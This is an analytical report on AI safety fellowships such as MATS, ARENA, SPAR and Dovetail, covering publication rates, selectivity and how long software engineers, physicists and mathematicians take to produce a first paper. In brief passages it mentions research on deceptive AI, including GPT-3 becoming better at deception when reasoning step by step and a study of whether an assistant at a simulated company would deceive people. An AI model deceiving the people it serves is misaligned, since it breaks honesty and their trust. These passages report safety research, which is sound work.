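MATS also reports that, as of September 2026, 631 people in total had taken part in the program and had helped produce more than 220 research papers, or about 0.35 papers per person. The cohort table puts the share of participants who published at 69% for programs 5 to 8, so the ratio does not mean that a participant has a 35% chance of publishing.

Both figures can be right because fellows often coauthor papers. The summer 2024 page lists three fellows on a paper about how neural networks learn the operations of mathematical groups, and three on a paper about detecting invented names and citations in a model's answers. Each paper adds one to MATS's total and can add three people to the table's published column.

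The medians in the cohort table support this. The median fellow in 6.1 had three publications, for instance, and the median fellow in 7.1 had two. Combined with the counts of published fellows, these medians imply that fellows in programs 5 to 9 alone appear as authors at least 287 times. That is more than the 220 or so papers MATS reports for its entire history, probably mainly because fellows share authorship of some papers. The tracker may also include later papers that MATS leaves out of its total.

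The 631 participants also include many who had little time to publish. The ninth program had 87 fellows and MATS planned for 120 in the tenth, so roughly a third of all participants started in 2026. Each new cohort raises the number of participants immediately but the number of papers only months later. When MATS grows quickly, papers per person can fall even if fellows publish as fast as before.

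The total also does not show how much a fellow contributed. One paper on the summer 2024 page introduces a test that compares AI agents with human experts at machine-learning research. It has 23 authors, and MATS credits one of its fellows among them. Another paper, on interpreting the probes that researchers use to read a model's internal states, has two authors, one of them a fellow. Each counts as one paper in the total, and either is enough to put a fellow in the table's published column.

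## Preparation before admission

Publication counts for fellowships start on the first day of the program, but many fellows have already been preparing for months by then. Nearly half of the applicants whom mentors wanted for MATS's summer 2026 program had applied to MATS before. No program appears to have published when each fellow started preparing, so any estimate has to draw on application records, career profiles and the timetables of preparatory courses.

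### Returning applicants at MATS

The summer 2026 application form asked people whether they had applied to MATS before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares the 567 who said yes with the 1,633 who said no. In the last stage of selection, each stream made a ranked list of the applicants it wanted. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 189 people were on at least one list, of whom 126 received offers and 63 were waitlisted.

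| | Returning applicants | First-time applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 567 | 1,633 |
| Ranked by a stream | 86 (**15.2%**) | 102 (**6.2%**) |
| Reached the last stage (empirical) | 278 | 513 |
| Ranked, of those who reached it | 72 (**25.9%**) | 75 (**14.6%**) |

Returning applicants were 2.4 times as likely as first-timers to make a list. They were about 1.6 times as likely to reach the last stage and, once there, 1.8 times as likely to make a list, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Mentors' own choices therefore contributed at least as much to the gap as the earlier stages, in which software scored the applications. The commentary below the table attributes most of the gap to those earlier stages, but these figures do not support that.

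The records contain one inconsistency. The comparison includes 791 people at the last stage, but the count of applicants by track shows only 638 from the empirical track at that stage. If the other 153 did not apply to empirical streams, both percentages in the bottom row are too low. The gap between them would change only if those 153 came disproportionately from one group.

### Why returning applicants do better

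The most encouraging explanation is that people improve between applications. Returning applicants had a higher average score for research, technical and soft skills (1.93, against 1.51 for first-timers), but this compares two groups at one time. Nobody has published scores for the same people from two successive rounds.

If applicants do improve, time alone is probably not enough. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether ranked applicants had been involved in AI safety for longer. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one had been involved longer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The number of different kinds of AI safety activity applicants listed predicted ranking barely better than chance. Six months on one good project may well help an applicant more than two years of reading groups, but the form recorded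 only the number of years.

Self-selection could produce the whole gap without anyone improving. Suppose that 27% of first-time applicants have a 15% chance of making a list and the other 73% have a 3% chance. Together they succeed 6.2% of the time, the same rate as MATS's first-time applicants. If only the stronger group reapplies after a rejection, returning applicants will succeed about 15% of the time with the same skills as before. Something like this is likely, since people who came close have more reason to try again. The gap is narrowed, however, by the best first-time applicants getting in and having no need to return.

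The third possibility is familiarity with the application. This should have mattered less than usual in 2026, because MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. Each stream had previously reviewed its own, so returning applicants had no experience of the new early stages. The last stage was more like the old process because individual streams set the questions, and applicants who had answered such questions before might answer them better.

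Returning applicants and first-timers had almost the same average score at the last stage (2.51 and 2.44), yet mentors clearly preferred the returning applicants. The mentors must have been responding to something the scores mostly didn't measure, perhaps a more relevant project, a better research proposal or practice at writing one.

The data are not enough to separate these explanations because applicants could answer only yes or no. The form did not record when they had last applied or how close they had come to admission, and someone who had turned down an earlier offer could also have answered yes. A better test would pair each returning applicant's new application with their previous one and have reviewers score both without knowing which came first. If the second applications scored no higher, self-selection would be the more likely explanation.

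Returning applicants had been trying to get in for a while. The winter and summer 2026 programs started about five months apart, so someone who had applied to the winter program had probably waited at least that long between applications.

### Moving from one fellowship to another

Some people prepare for one fellowship by doing another. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships that could plausibly lead straight to a job. The fellowships included MATS, Pivotal and PIBBSS, as well as programs in policy and journalism. Eighty people (12.4%) had done another fellowship before, and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards.

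Of 218 people at MATS, 33 (15.1%) had done another fellowship before and 15 (6.9%) did one afterwards, whereas at ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, 9.5% had done one before and 20.2% did one afterwards. This fits MATS's reputation as a program people work up to.

Clay concluded that fellowships mostly recruit people who have not already done one. That may be true, but 12.4% is probably too low an estimate of the share who had. The study included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people are less likely to list a junior program once they have a more prestigious one. Clay acknowledges both problems. The share who did another fellowship afterwards is probably too low as well, because some people in the study were still in their first.

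MATS had its strongest links with programs that newcomers often use as preparation. Counting moves in both directions, thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and the ARENA engineering course. Even if all these moves had been into MATS, they would involve at most 13% of the MATS profiles.

The study reports the order of fellowships but not the months between them, so it doesn't show how long preparation took. It also doesn't record independent study with a textbook and a rented computer, so a fellow with no earlier fellowship may have studied alone for a year.

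### Introductory courses and ARENA

For people who want to improve their chances of admission, MATS recommends research programs such as SPAR, technical courses such as ARENA and ML4Good, and self-directed projects with published results. 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organizations how newcomers should build their skills (*Survey results*, 2025), and they most often named BlueDot's introductory courses. MATS came third, which shows that employers think of it partly as training.

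Programs give similar advice to the people they turn down. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, examined rejection letters from more than 20 organizations. Almost all told people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot. The post also places the programs on a ladder, with BlueDot near the bottom, SPAR and ARENA in the middle, and MATS and Anthropic's fellowship at the top. Its author filled in the ladder with help from Claude and calls the placements "somewhat vibes based", so the ladder gives a reasonable picture of what people recommend but doesn't show what fellows did.

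ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the best documented of these courses. It runs for five weeks in London, and the first week is optional. Participants spend a week each on neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, then a final week on a small project. They work in pairs on programming exercises, which include building a small language model from scratch. ARENA (2025) lists MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal among the places its alumni have gone next.

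For its reports on the autumn 2025, winter 2026 and summer 2026 courses, ARENA asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone.

| Course | Participants | Applications | Application deadline to last day | Estimated time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 27 | about 280 | 15 weeks | 10.8 weeks |
| January–February 2026 | 29 | about 370 | 16 weeks | 9.4 weeks |
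| May–June 2026 | 26 | 571 | 16 weeks | 9.6 weeks |

The estimates cover the four taught weeks, so participants thought the course had saved them five to seven weeks of study. But someone who has to wait for the course to begin loses most of that saving. The course started 10 or 11 weeks after the application deadline, which is about as long as participants thought they would have needed to learn the material alone.

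These are guesses by people who had just finished an enjoyable course, and they assume the person would have kept going alone. One participant in the summer course thought its main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. I think many people take courses for that reason, which makes ten weeks an optimistic figure for studying alone.

ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level" program. Applicants have to pass a coding test and an interview, and the average participant already rated their understanding of neural networks at around 6 out of 10. The ten weeks therefore do not include learning to program. Career switchers with a technical background often meet this standard. The winter course had seven software engineers, and the summer course drew doctoral students and postdocs from fields such as neuroscience and particle physics.

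None of the three reports gives publication figures, but they do give job figures. Six of the 26 participants in summer 2026 had full-time AI safety jobs lined up by the end of the course, but all six had secured them before it began. Two others had entered hiring processes as a direct result of taking part. Eight of the 26 had arrived from AI safety work or another fellowship, so people do not always go through the career stages in order.

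People who cannot leave their jobs can study ARENA's curriculum part time. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week version in Sydney and Melbourne, from March to May 2025, with full-day sessions on Saturdays and about three and a half hours of study during the week. The course took roughly 140 hours, including breaks, and left out reinforcement learning. Nineteen of the 21 participants finished. On average, they put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum on their own at 42%.

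TARA also gives a rare indication of how often a preparatory course leads directly to a paper. When the organizers wrote their report, one of the 19 was turning a course project into a research paper, three had found part-time AI safety roles, and one had accepted a place in a research program.

### Supervised projects and self-study

SPAR is the usual next step for someone who has the technical skills but has never done research. It does not require research experience, and SPAR says many successful participants had none. In spring 2026, applications closed on 14 January and projects ran from 16 February to 16 May, four months from the application deadline to the end of the projects.

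SPAR has become harder to get into. Kairos (2026), which runs the program, reported 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. That is roughly one place for every ten applicants, so some people will now need to prepare for SPAR too.

SPAR tells applicants that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with participants as co-authors, but the available totals suggest a lower rate. An unofficial copy of Kairos's home page from around autumn 2025 lists more than 800 people supported and more than 50 publications. That autumn's round had 309 participants on 80 projects, about four per project. If earlier rounds were similar, 800 people would have worked on about 200 projects, and about a quarter of them would have led to a publication. However, the publication count may leave out preprints, and recent projects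 had had little time to produce anything.

Individual mentors can do much better. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes three SPAR projects with 15 participants, and the Center expects all three to lead to publications. If they do, some participants may already have a first paper when they reach a fellowship like MATS.

Estimates for self-study vary widely. *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering*, an older guide, suggests 700 to 1,400 hours, which is 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week or four to eight months full time. Its author was still working toward a research engineering job and based the figure mostly on other guides and conversations. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, by someone BlueDot hired, advises people to expect about a year of study and job hunting. Neither guide estimates how long it takes to produce a paper.

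*New talent is coming to AI safety* interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, most of whom had also spent hundreds of hours on activities such as courses, applications and conferences. Many came from policy, law or operations, so their hours are only loosely relevant to a physicist learning to run experiments.

Some people need very little preparation specific to AI safety. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who got into the autumn 2026 program after 35 to 40 hours of work on the application, with no machine-learning experience on their résumé. But the applicant had degree-level mathematics and computer science and had already written three research papers in other areas, so their preparation for research had taken years, even though little of it concerned AI safety.

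### From serious preparation to a first paper

The table below adds up the months each step takes for two hypothetical people who already program well and prepare full time. One studies alone and gets into MATS on the first attempt. The other takes ARENA, does a SPAR project and gets into MATS on the second attempt.

| Step | Faster route | Slower route | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical basics | 2.3 | 3.6 | Ten weeks of self-study, or ARENA from application deadline to last day |
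| Supervised project | 0 | 4 | SPAR from application deadline to last day |
| One unsuccessful application | 0 | 4 | Approximate gap between MATS programs since June 2026 |
| Waiting for MATS to begin | 4.4 | 4.4 | Application deadline to first day, January 2027 program |
| First day to first publication | 4 | 11 | Range for a typical fellow, from MATS's publication tracker |
| **Estimated total** | **11** | **27** | |

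The total of 11 to 27 months is an estimate, because nobody has published records that follow people from their first month of study to their first paper. The durations of the steps come from different groups of people, and the steps can overlap. Doing a SPAR project while waiting to reapply to MATS would cut about four months, shortening the slower route to just under two years. Someone who keeps a full-time job while learning the basics could easily take longer than 27 months.

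Kairos now gives a much shorter estimate of 5 to 9 months for its most promising participants to have an impact, down from its earlier estimate of 1 to 3 years. But it does not define impact or publish the underlying dates, and for SPAR the figure refers to roughly the top tenth of participants. A participant could produce a first paper that quickly if it came from the preparatory project itself. Ten weeks of study and a four-month SPAR round together take a little over six months, so a participant whose team posts a preprint promptly could have one before starting at MATS.

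The range of 11 to 27 months also covers only people who eventually get a place and publish. MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants, and someone who never gets in may spend just as long on the first three steps.

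## Histories of physicists, mathematicians and software engineers

The estimate of 11 to 27 months was for someone who already programs well, as most software engineers do but not every physicist or mathematician does. No fellowship appears to publish how long its fellows take to produce a first paper, broken down by previous occupation. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists the link between academic background and people's path through multiple fellowships as a question that could still be studied with its data. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* groups respondents by highest degree (40% bachelor's, 40% master's and 20% PhD) but not by field. Any comparison between backgrounds therefore relies on one mentor's list of fellows, MATS's admission scores and about ten individual careers.

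### Who gets into Nanda's stream

In August 2025, Neel Nanda listed what the 33 fellows in his four most recent cohorts had been doing before they joined.

| Before the stream | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning PhD students and recent graduates | 9 |
| Undergraduates | 7 |
| Software engineers | **5** |
| Machine-learning master's students | 3 |
| Independent researchers | 3 |
| Quantitative traders | 2 |
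| Physics PhD student | **1** |
| Machine-learning postdoc | 1 |
| Neuroscience postdoc | 1 |
| Entrepreneur | 1 |

Thirteen of the 33 came from academic machine learning. None are listed as mathematicians, although some of the undergraduates and traders may well have studied mathematics.

Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had little experience of interpretability, but they may still have done other research. A doctoral student who has spent three years training image models may never have studied the internals of a language model, but already knows how to design an experiment, notice a bug in the results and write a paper. That student needs a few months of reading to catch up. A software engineer who is new to interpretability has to learn those research skills as well.

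Nanda says almost all recent fellows publish a conference paper, so most of the five engineers presumably did too. Even if three of the 33 fellows, all engineers, had failed to publish, the other two engineers would have published. But Nanda's two-week sprint had already screened out the engineers who struggled with research, so these five are weak evidence about engineers in general.

### How MATS weights skills

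For its summer 2026 program, MATS gave applicants to the empirical track a single score. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills,

where the technical part is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Multiplied out, machine-learning engineering makes up 17.5% of the total, software engineering 10.5% and mathematics only 7%.

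MATS also adjusts the research score for relevance. Experience close to the streams an applicant chose counts in full, adjacent experience counts for 85% and distant experience for 60%. A physicist with top marks for research in a distant field would lose 20 points out of 100, and top marks in mathematics are worth only 7.

The roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants then applied to individual streams, whose mentors ranked the people they wanted. The analysis estimated how each skill affected an applicant's odds of being ranked by at least one stream of a given type, holding the other skills constant. The table shows the factor by which those odds change when a skill score rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between applicants. A value of 2 means the odds double, and a value below 1 means they fall.

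| Skill | Interpretability (8 streams) | Dangerous-capability tests (11 streams) | Control and oversight (13 streams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, adjusted for relevance | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | **1.6** |
| Mathematics | **3.2** | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Interpretability mentors favored applicants strong in mathematics, while control and oversight mentors favored software engineers. According to the commentary below the original table, control streams weighted mathematics strongly negatively, but the coefficient is slightly positive. For streams that test models for dangerous capabilities, no technical skill mattered much, and the five scores together predicted the mentors' choices only moderately well.

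These estimates are rough. Only 41 people made an interpretability list, and the calculation leaves out about half of the applicants because they lacked a complete set of scores. It also includes only people who had passed the earlier cut. Applicants with weak research records could have passed only by being strong elsewhere, which can distort the apparent value of each skill.

The difference for mathematics is large enough to take seriously. Mathematics counts for 7% of the score that decides which applicants reach the mentors, yet it was the best predictor of whom interpretability mentors chose. The score may therefore have screened out some mathematicians whom those mentors would have liked. These figures exclude Nanda's stream, which selects its fellows separately.

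### Software engineers

Jay Bailey's career is unusually well documented, including his mistakes. He had a computer science degree, had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years, including a year and a half at Amazon, and had completed half of an online machine learning course. In mid-2022 he won an alignment study grant worth 75% of his previous earnings as a contractor. He studied about 20 hours a week, with paid tutors. Over five months he reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, built a small language model from scratch and finished most of an engineering curriculum.

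Bailey had expected to need a full course in linear algebra before using PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, but this turned out to be "very far from true". He had also planned to concentrate on reinforcement learning, but after a couple of months he saw the field moving toward language models and changed his plan. He thinks he would probably not have gotten into MATS otherwise. By the end of 2022 he had completed part of the program online and been invited to do two months of research in Berkeley.

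The research went less well than the studying, and by his own account Bailey did not get a lot done. Projects were not ready when the fellows arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another fellow found that GPT-3 became better at deception when it reasoned step by step, and they wrote up the result within two days. Their mentor asked them not to publish it, fearing that it would help people make models more capable. Bailey also spent much of his time on mathematics, which he later thought was a mistake for someone whose strength was engineering.

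He then tried for Nanda's stream and reached the research sprint. His partner did most of the work in the first week and suggested that they finish separately. Bailey gave up a few days later, and the partner got in. Bailey had already accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project with another researcher, Joseph Bloom. After a slow start, they worked well together with Bloom doing the analysis and Bailey taking over engineering tasks that would have slowed Bloom down. They published a forum post together, and in late 2023 the British government's AI task force hired Bailey.

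Nearly a year and a half after his grant began, Bailey had a job in the field and had co-written a forum post, but he had no paper. A publication tracker would list him as unpublished and omit an apparently useful result. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, later presented an improved version of it at an international summit.

Nina Panickssery studied biomedical engineering and worked as a software engineer at Stripe, a payments company, before joining MATS in summer 2023. Her project was about steering a model's behavior by changing its internal activity. The method averages the differences in that activity between pairs of contrasting answers, such as a flattering and a frank one. Adding the average back in while the model writes makes it more flattering, and subtracting it makes it less so.

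Panickssery and her co-authors posted the preprint in December 2023, about six months after the program began. According to MATS's *Nina Panickssery*, the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing, and she became a research scientist at Anthropic. The cohort had four weeks of remote training, eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension, so she probably needed much of the extension to finish the preprint. The six months don't include any time she spent learning machine learning at Stripe.

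Lucy Farnik was faster still, measured by time to a submitted paper. Farnik became a senior developer at a startup at 18 and kept the job through a computer science degree. The university profile *Lucy Farnik* dates the start of Farnik's AI research to the end of January 2023, and then mentions a paper submitted to NeurIPS. If the paper was submitted for that year's May deadline, it took less than four months. But Farnik was second author, working with people from Oxford and Berkeley, and the paper may not have been accepted.

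Engineers' main advantage is that they can be useful before they can do research. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says strong software engineers could apply right away for jobs contributing to experiments, even without machine-learning experience. It quotes a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team for hiring research engineers: whether the candidate can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. At Bailey's pace of 20 hours a week, 300 hours would take 15 weeks.

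Reproducing a paper tests engineering skill and some knowledge of machine learning, but it doesn't require the engineer to find a research question. Bailey never found his own direction in interpretability, and he did his best work there once Bloom was setting the tasks. An engineer can quickly join a project where someone else sets the tasks, but becoming its first author takes longer because the first author has to decide which experiment to run next.

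### An engineer who left

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a four-year attempt that ended without a research career. The writer had finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from any other alignment researchers.

| Dates | Main activity |
|---|---|
| April 2016 – March 2017 | Experiments on interrupting learning agents, as a research student, and many job applications |
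| April – December 2017 | Part-time job, and a software project meant to impress a possible employer |
| May – December 2018 | Part-time job, an unsuccessful application to the research organization Ought, and improvements to its software |
| December 2018 – February 2019 | A program exploring how an AI could split questions into smaller ones, with funding from the researcher Paul Christiano |
| June 2019 – February 2020 | Reading, choosing among 23 project ideas, studying machine learning for the third time, and experiments |
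| March 2020 | Left after two funds rejected his applications |

He wrote up his first experiments, but none of his results were strong enough to persuade a funder to continue. He thought he knew more than other young researchers in the field about making good software, writing, and working professionally. But they knew more about mathematics, machine learning, and how to do research, which seemed to matter more.

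His explanation of what went wrong changed. In March 2020 he thought his biggest mistake had been trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning, and that studying machine learning for two years first would have made him much quicker later. By December he had decided that starting with projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area, so that each built on the last. The second explanation fits the table better, since almost every row starts a new topic.

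His attempt also predates most of the programs covered here. He could not have applied to MATS in 2016, and he had funding for only nine months of the four years. His history is therefore weak evidence of how long a fellow would take. It is more informative about people who never get a place in a program and continue alone.

### Physicists

Jesse Hoogland finished a master's degree in theoretical physics in Amsterdam in 2021, spent the next year on a health technology startup, and joined the third MATS program in winter 2022–23. In an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he called the program the turning point after which he worked on AI safety full time.

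Hoogland had already worked on neural networks as a physics student. His bachelor's and master's theses both applied statistical physics to them, and their subjects included the Boltzmann machine, an early neural network based on a model of magnetism. By the time he entered MATS, he had studied relevant theory for years and had been reading about the risks of AI since 2015.

Jesse Hoogland's first major output from MATS was a research direction. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training and helped organize two conferences that led to a research agenda. He now directs Timaeus, an organization that pursues that agenda. A preprint with Hoogland as first author appeared in February 2024, a little over a year after his cohort began and about two and a half years after his degree. A count of papers at the end of his MATS program would have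 missed what became its most important result.

Steven Byrnes, another physicist, switched more slowly and without a fellowship. He took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, while working full-time and raising children. His first original ideas were bad. He blogged about different ones for about a year before applying for a grant. One fund rejected his application, but another funder offered him a grant a few months later. Going from hobbyist to funded researcher took him most of two years, though he spent only a fraction of that time on alignment.

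Dewi Gould's record shows how easily a fellowship can get credit for earlier preparation. Gould, who has a PhD in mathematical physics from Oxford, became an Astra fellow on 1 January 2026 and had a paper accepted by ICML, a top conference, on 1 May, according to the personal web page *Dewi S.W. Gould*. Those four months understate how long the move from physics took. Review takes months, so the paper must have been nearly finished when the fellowship began. Gould had made the transition earlier, as a postdoc working on AI for air traffic control, and already had two AI papers dated 2025.

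A physics degree can also lead to work other than experiments on models. Naci Cankaya, who has a master's in physics, did research on AI hardware and its supply chains at SPAR and MATS, and now works on ways to verify that countries are keeping to agreements about AI. Cankaya was at MATS in summer 2025, according to MATS's *Naci Cankaya*. Einar Urdshals finished a PhD in theoretical physics and worked on interpretability and theory at AI Safety Camp. According to ERA's *Our Fellows*, Urdshals then used singular learning theory to study transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on algorithmic tasks. This theory, which Hoogland also works on, relates the geometry of a model's training problem to the structure that forms inside the model.

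Physicists usually arrive with practice at building simplified models and checking them against data, and those who studied statistical physics can apply it directly. Hoogland, Urdshals and Gould still had to learn how machine learning researchers run and judge experiments. All three had some contact with AI before the fellowships discussed here, so their histories don't show how long that learning takes someone starting from nothing.

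### Mathematicians in experimental work

Olli Järviniemi completed a PhD in pure mathematics at the University of Turku. According to ERA's *2024 Mentors*, by 2024 he was running experiments on deceptive AI as a visiting fellow at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley.

On 6 May 2024, Järviniemi and Evan Hubinger, who also mentored Panickssery and Hoogland, posted a paper on whether a language model working as an assistant at a simulated company would deceive people. Järviniemi had already published a case study of deception on a forum, and he posted two other pieces on language models the same month, so he evidently worked in small steps and published as he went. There is no record of when he began learning to run experiments, so his case shows that a pure mathematician can switch to alignment research but not how long the switch takes.

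The mathematics of machine learning is probably not the subject to learn first, even for a mathematician tempted by it. *My experience building mathematical ML skills with a course* describes a summer 2023 course with about 40 lectures, homework and exams. The course taught the main theoretical concepts well, but the writer hesitated to recommend it to people just entering alignment. 80,000 Hours also considers mathematics much less important to learn than programming and basic, practical machine learning.

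### Mathematicians in theoretical work

Mathematicians can use what they already know in theoretical alignment research. During a 2024 fellowship at PIBBSS, Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, derived additional terms in a central formula of singular learning theory. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* reports that he also extended a standard statistical tool to cases the theory needs. He started with an established theory, a well-defined gap in it and expert knowledge of the mathematics. The same retrospective reports that the 2024 fellows were more senior on average than the 2023 fellows and produced more publication-ready research.

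Less experienced people working on less settled questions take longer. Dovetail is a small group that works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. It paid four fellows for about three months. They wrote four posts explaining existing ideas, two with small original results and two giving opinions, but no papers. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* says that the fellows spent most of their time getting up to speed, as different people had in an earlier project, and concludes that it takes "about three months to on-board people".

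The fellows were also working part time. Dovetail had paid them about $24,000 in total at $25 an hour, which comes to about 960 hours, or 240 each. A MATS fellow works twice that in 12 weeks, so three months at Dovetail equals about six full-time weeks, and few MATS fellows would have a paper by then either.

Dovetail's leader had other explanations for the lack of papers. In an experimental project, someone can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyze the results within three months, and the outcome often makes a coherent paper even if the hypothesis was wrong. A failed attempt at a proof usually leaves nothing to publish. The leader also blamed their own limited skill, because they had produced no result in three years of research and knew of others who had managed similar work in three months.

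Dovetail then extended the fellowship by four months. Dovetail (2025) advertised the next fellowship as ten weeks with a possible extension to a full year, which is probably more realistic. Fellows can also save time by starting from someone else's theorem. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces a talk by Santiago Cifuentes on extending a published proof that capable agents must contain a model of their world. The original proof didn't cover agents that act partly at random or worlds the agent can only partly see, and Cifuentes set out to include both.

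*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents open problems intended to give every mathematician a starting point in the field. It also points to a larger public collection of problems and to an atlas of machine-checked proofs that also checks submitted solutions. A newcomer could start on one of these problems the same day and quickly find out whether a proof is correct.

It is much harder to find out whether the theorem matters for safety. In *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a 2026 forum discussion, one commenter called many of the field's problems ill-defined or intractable. An example is how an agent should reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Researchers must first decide what a good answer would look like, which is a philosophical question. They can also make the problem precise in a way that loses its connection to AI. Another commenter recalled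 that MIRI, an early alignment organization, tried to divide alignment into problems for mathematicians around 2012 to 2014 and later mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time.

Many more mathematicians may now move into alignment research. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, left academic mathematics to work on safety at OpenAI. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a mathematician who considers this the real story behind the year's headlines about AI and mathematics, and thinks many open problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical". It is too early to say how long these newcomers will take to produce research, and some are already having trouble entering the field. One mathematical physicist leaving a postdoc reported that the learning theory team at Resolution, a new research organization, had stopped taking applications because it had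 too many.

### How quickly can physicists and mathematicians start?

Physicists and mathematicians often hear that they can start research quickly, without first mastering the foundations of deep learning, because it is a much shallower field than theirs. The career histories that include dates partly support this, but they vary widely.

| Who | Clock starts | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farnik, software developer | First AI research, January 2023 | Conference submission as second author, probably May 2023 | Under 4 months |
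| Panickssery, software engineer | MATS, summer 2023 | Preprint as first author, December 2023 | About 6 months |
| Hoogland, physicist | MATS, winter 2022–23 | Preprint as first author, February 2024 | Just over a year |
| Bailey, software engineer | Study grant, mid-2022 | Joint forum post, by late 2023 | Up to 17 months |
| Dovetail's four fellows, mathematical theory | First day | Forum posts, no paper | 3 months, part time |
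| Computer science graduate in Kagoshima | April 2016 | Left the field | 4 years |

Both people who had conference papers or submissions within about six months were software engineers working with experienced researchers. But two people are far too few to show that engineers are faster than physicists. The rows also use different starting points. Counting from Bailey's first day in Berkeley would shorten his time by about five months, and counting from Hoogland's decision to switch would lengthen his by several months.

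The advice is right that missing theory rarely holds people back, and another semester of theory would not have helped either Bailey or the graduate in Kagoshima much. Bailey lost time by studying too much mathematics and waiting for a project. The graduate lost time by changing topics and applying for jobs, and a single application sometimes took him a week. He thought he lacked a grounding in machine learning, but he mostly meant practical skill.

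The advice is more misleading if readers take "start" to mean "publish". A physicist who joins an experimental project with a clear question can probably run experiments within weeks, because someone else has already decided what is worth testing. Byrnes, who chose his own questions, had to work through a round of bad ideas first. In theory, a mathematician may be able to prove things on the first day and still need three months to learn which results anyone would want. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move in from other quantitative fields "sometimes in less than a year", but warns that others may need several years to build their skills.

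Most of these histories are also old. Bailey and Panickssery were learning in 2022 and 2023, when newcomers wrote far more of their code by hand. By August 2025, Nanda was strongly recommending that applicants use language models, especially those new to the field. The models probably help physicists and mathematicians more than engineers, since programming is the skill the first two groups most often lack. Mathematicians may also be losing some of their own advantage to the models. In the 2026 forum discussion, academics described amateurs who asked a language model for a career-making proof and got one. Choosing the right theorem to prove is likely to become a larger part of the job.

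### Why published histories over-represent success

Programs choose to profile alumni who did well. Panickssery has a page on the MATS website partly because her paper won an award. Surveys have a similar bias. The 123 people who answered the alumni survey MATS sent in the third quarter of 2025 were disproportionately engaged and successful.

Published histories can overstate how often career switchers succeed, because those who succeed may be more likely to write about it or be profiled. Suppose 100 people try to switch, and 40 of them produce a paper within two years. Half of those 40 get a profile or write about their experience, but only three of the other 60 do. Readers will find 23 histories, of which 20 (87%) are successes, although only 40% of the whole group succeeded.

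Published histories also make career switchers look faster than they are, because of the same censoring that made MATS's newest cohort look unproductive in the publication tracker. Recent switchers who will need two years to produce research have nothing to report yet, so recent success stories come mainly from the fastest people.

Failed attempts are especially hard to find among physicists and mathematicians. A physicist who spends eight months on alignment and then returns to physics leaves a gap in their publications and perhaps some private notes. Both detailed accounts of failure here come from professional programmers who were used to writing on forums. *I'm leaving AI alignment* became its writer's most popular article on LessWrong, which suggests that readers had few such accounts. Bailey wrote his second account partly to show others that things had gone wrong for him and still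 worked out.

Leaving research can also be a good outcome. Thomas Larsen took part in two MATS programs and continued his work at MIRI. According to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, he then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. The profile reasonably presents this as a success, but someone counting papers would see only that a promising researcher had stopped producing them.

MATS could replace most of this guesswork with a table covering every fellow in the cohort, including those who had not published or had left the field. The table would need each fellow's earlier occupation and research experience, plus start and publication dates to estimate a typical time to a first paper.

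## How much is due to the program and how much to selection

Fellowships accept a small share of their applicants and choose people who already look likely to do good research. Some of them would have written a paper anyway. Even a table covering every fellow would not show how soon they would have published without the program.

### How selective MATS is

MATS has become much harder to get into as more people have applied.

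| Program | Applications | Admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 fellows | **15%** |
| Winter 2025 | 878 | at least 73 fellows | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 fellows | 7% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 87 fellows | 7% |
| Summer 2026 | about 2,200 | 126 offers | **6%** |

The three middle application counts come from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and include only completed applications. The last row counts offers, which not everyone accepts. For winter 2026, at least 117 people received offers and 87 took part.

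The averages also hide large differences between mentors. In winter 2023–24, the share of applicants a mentor accepted ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

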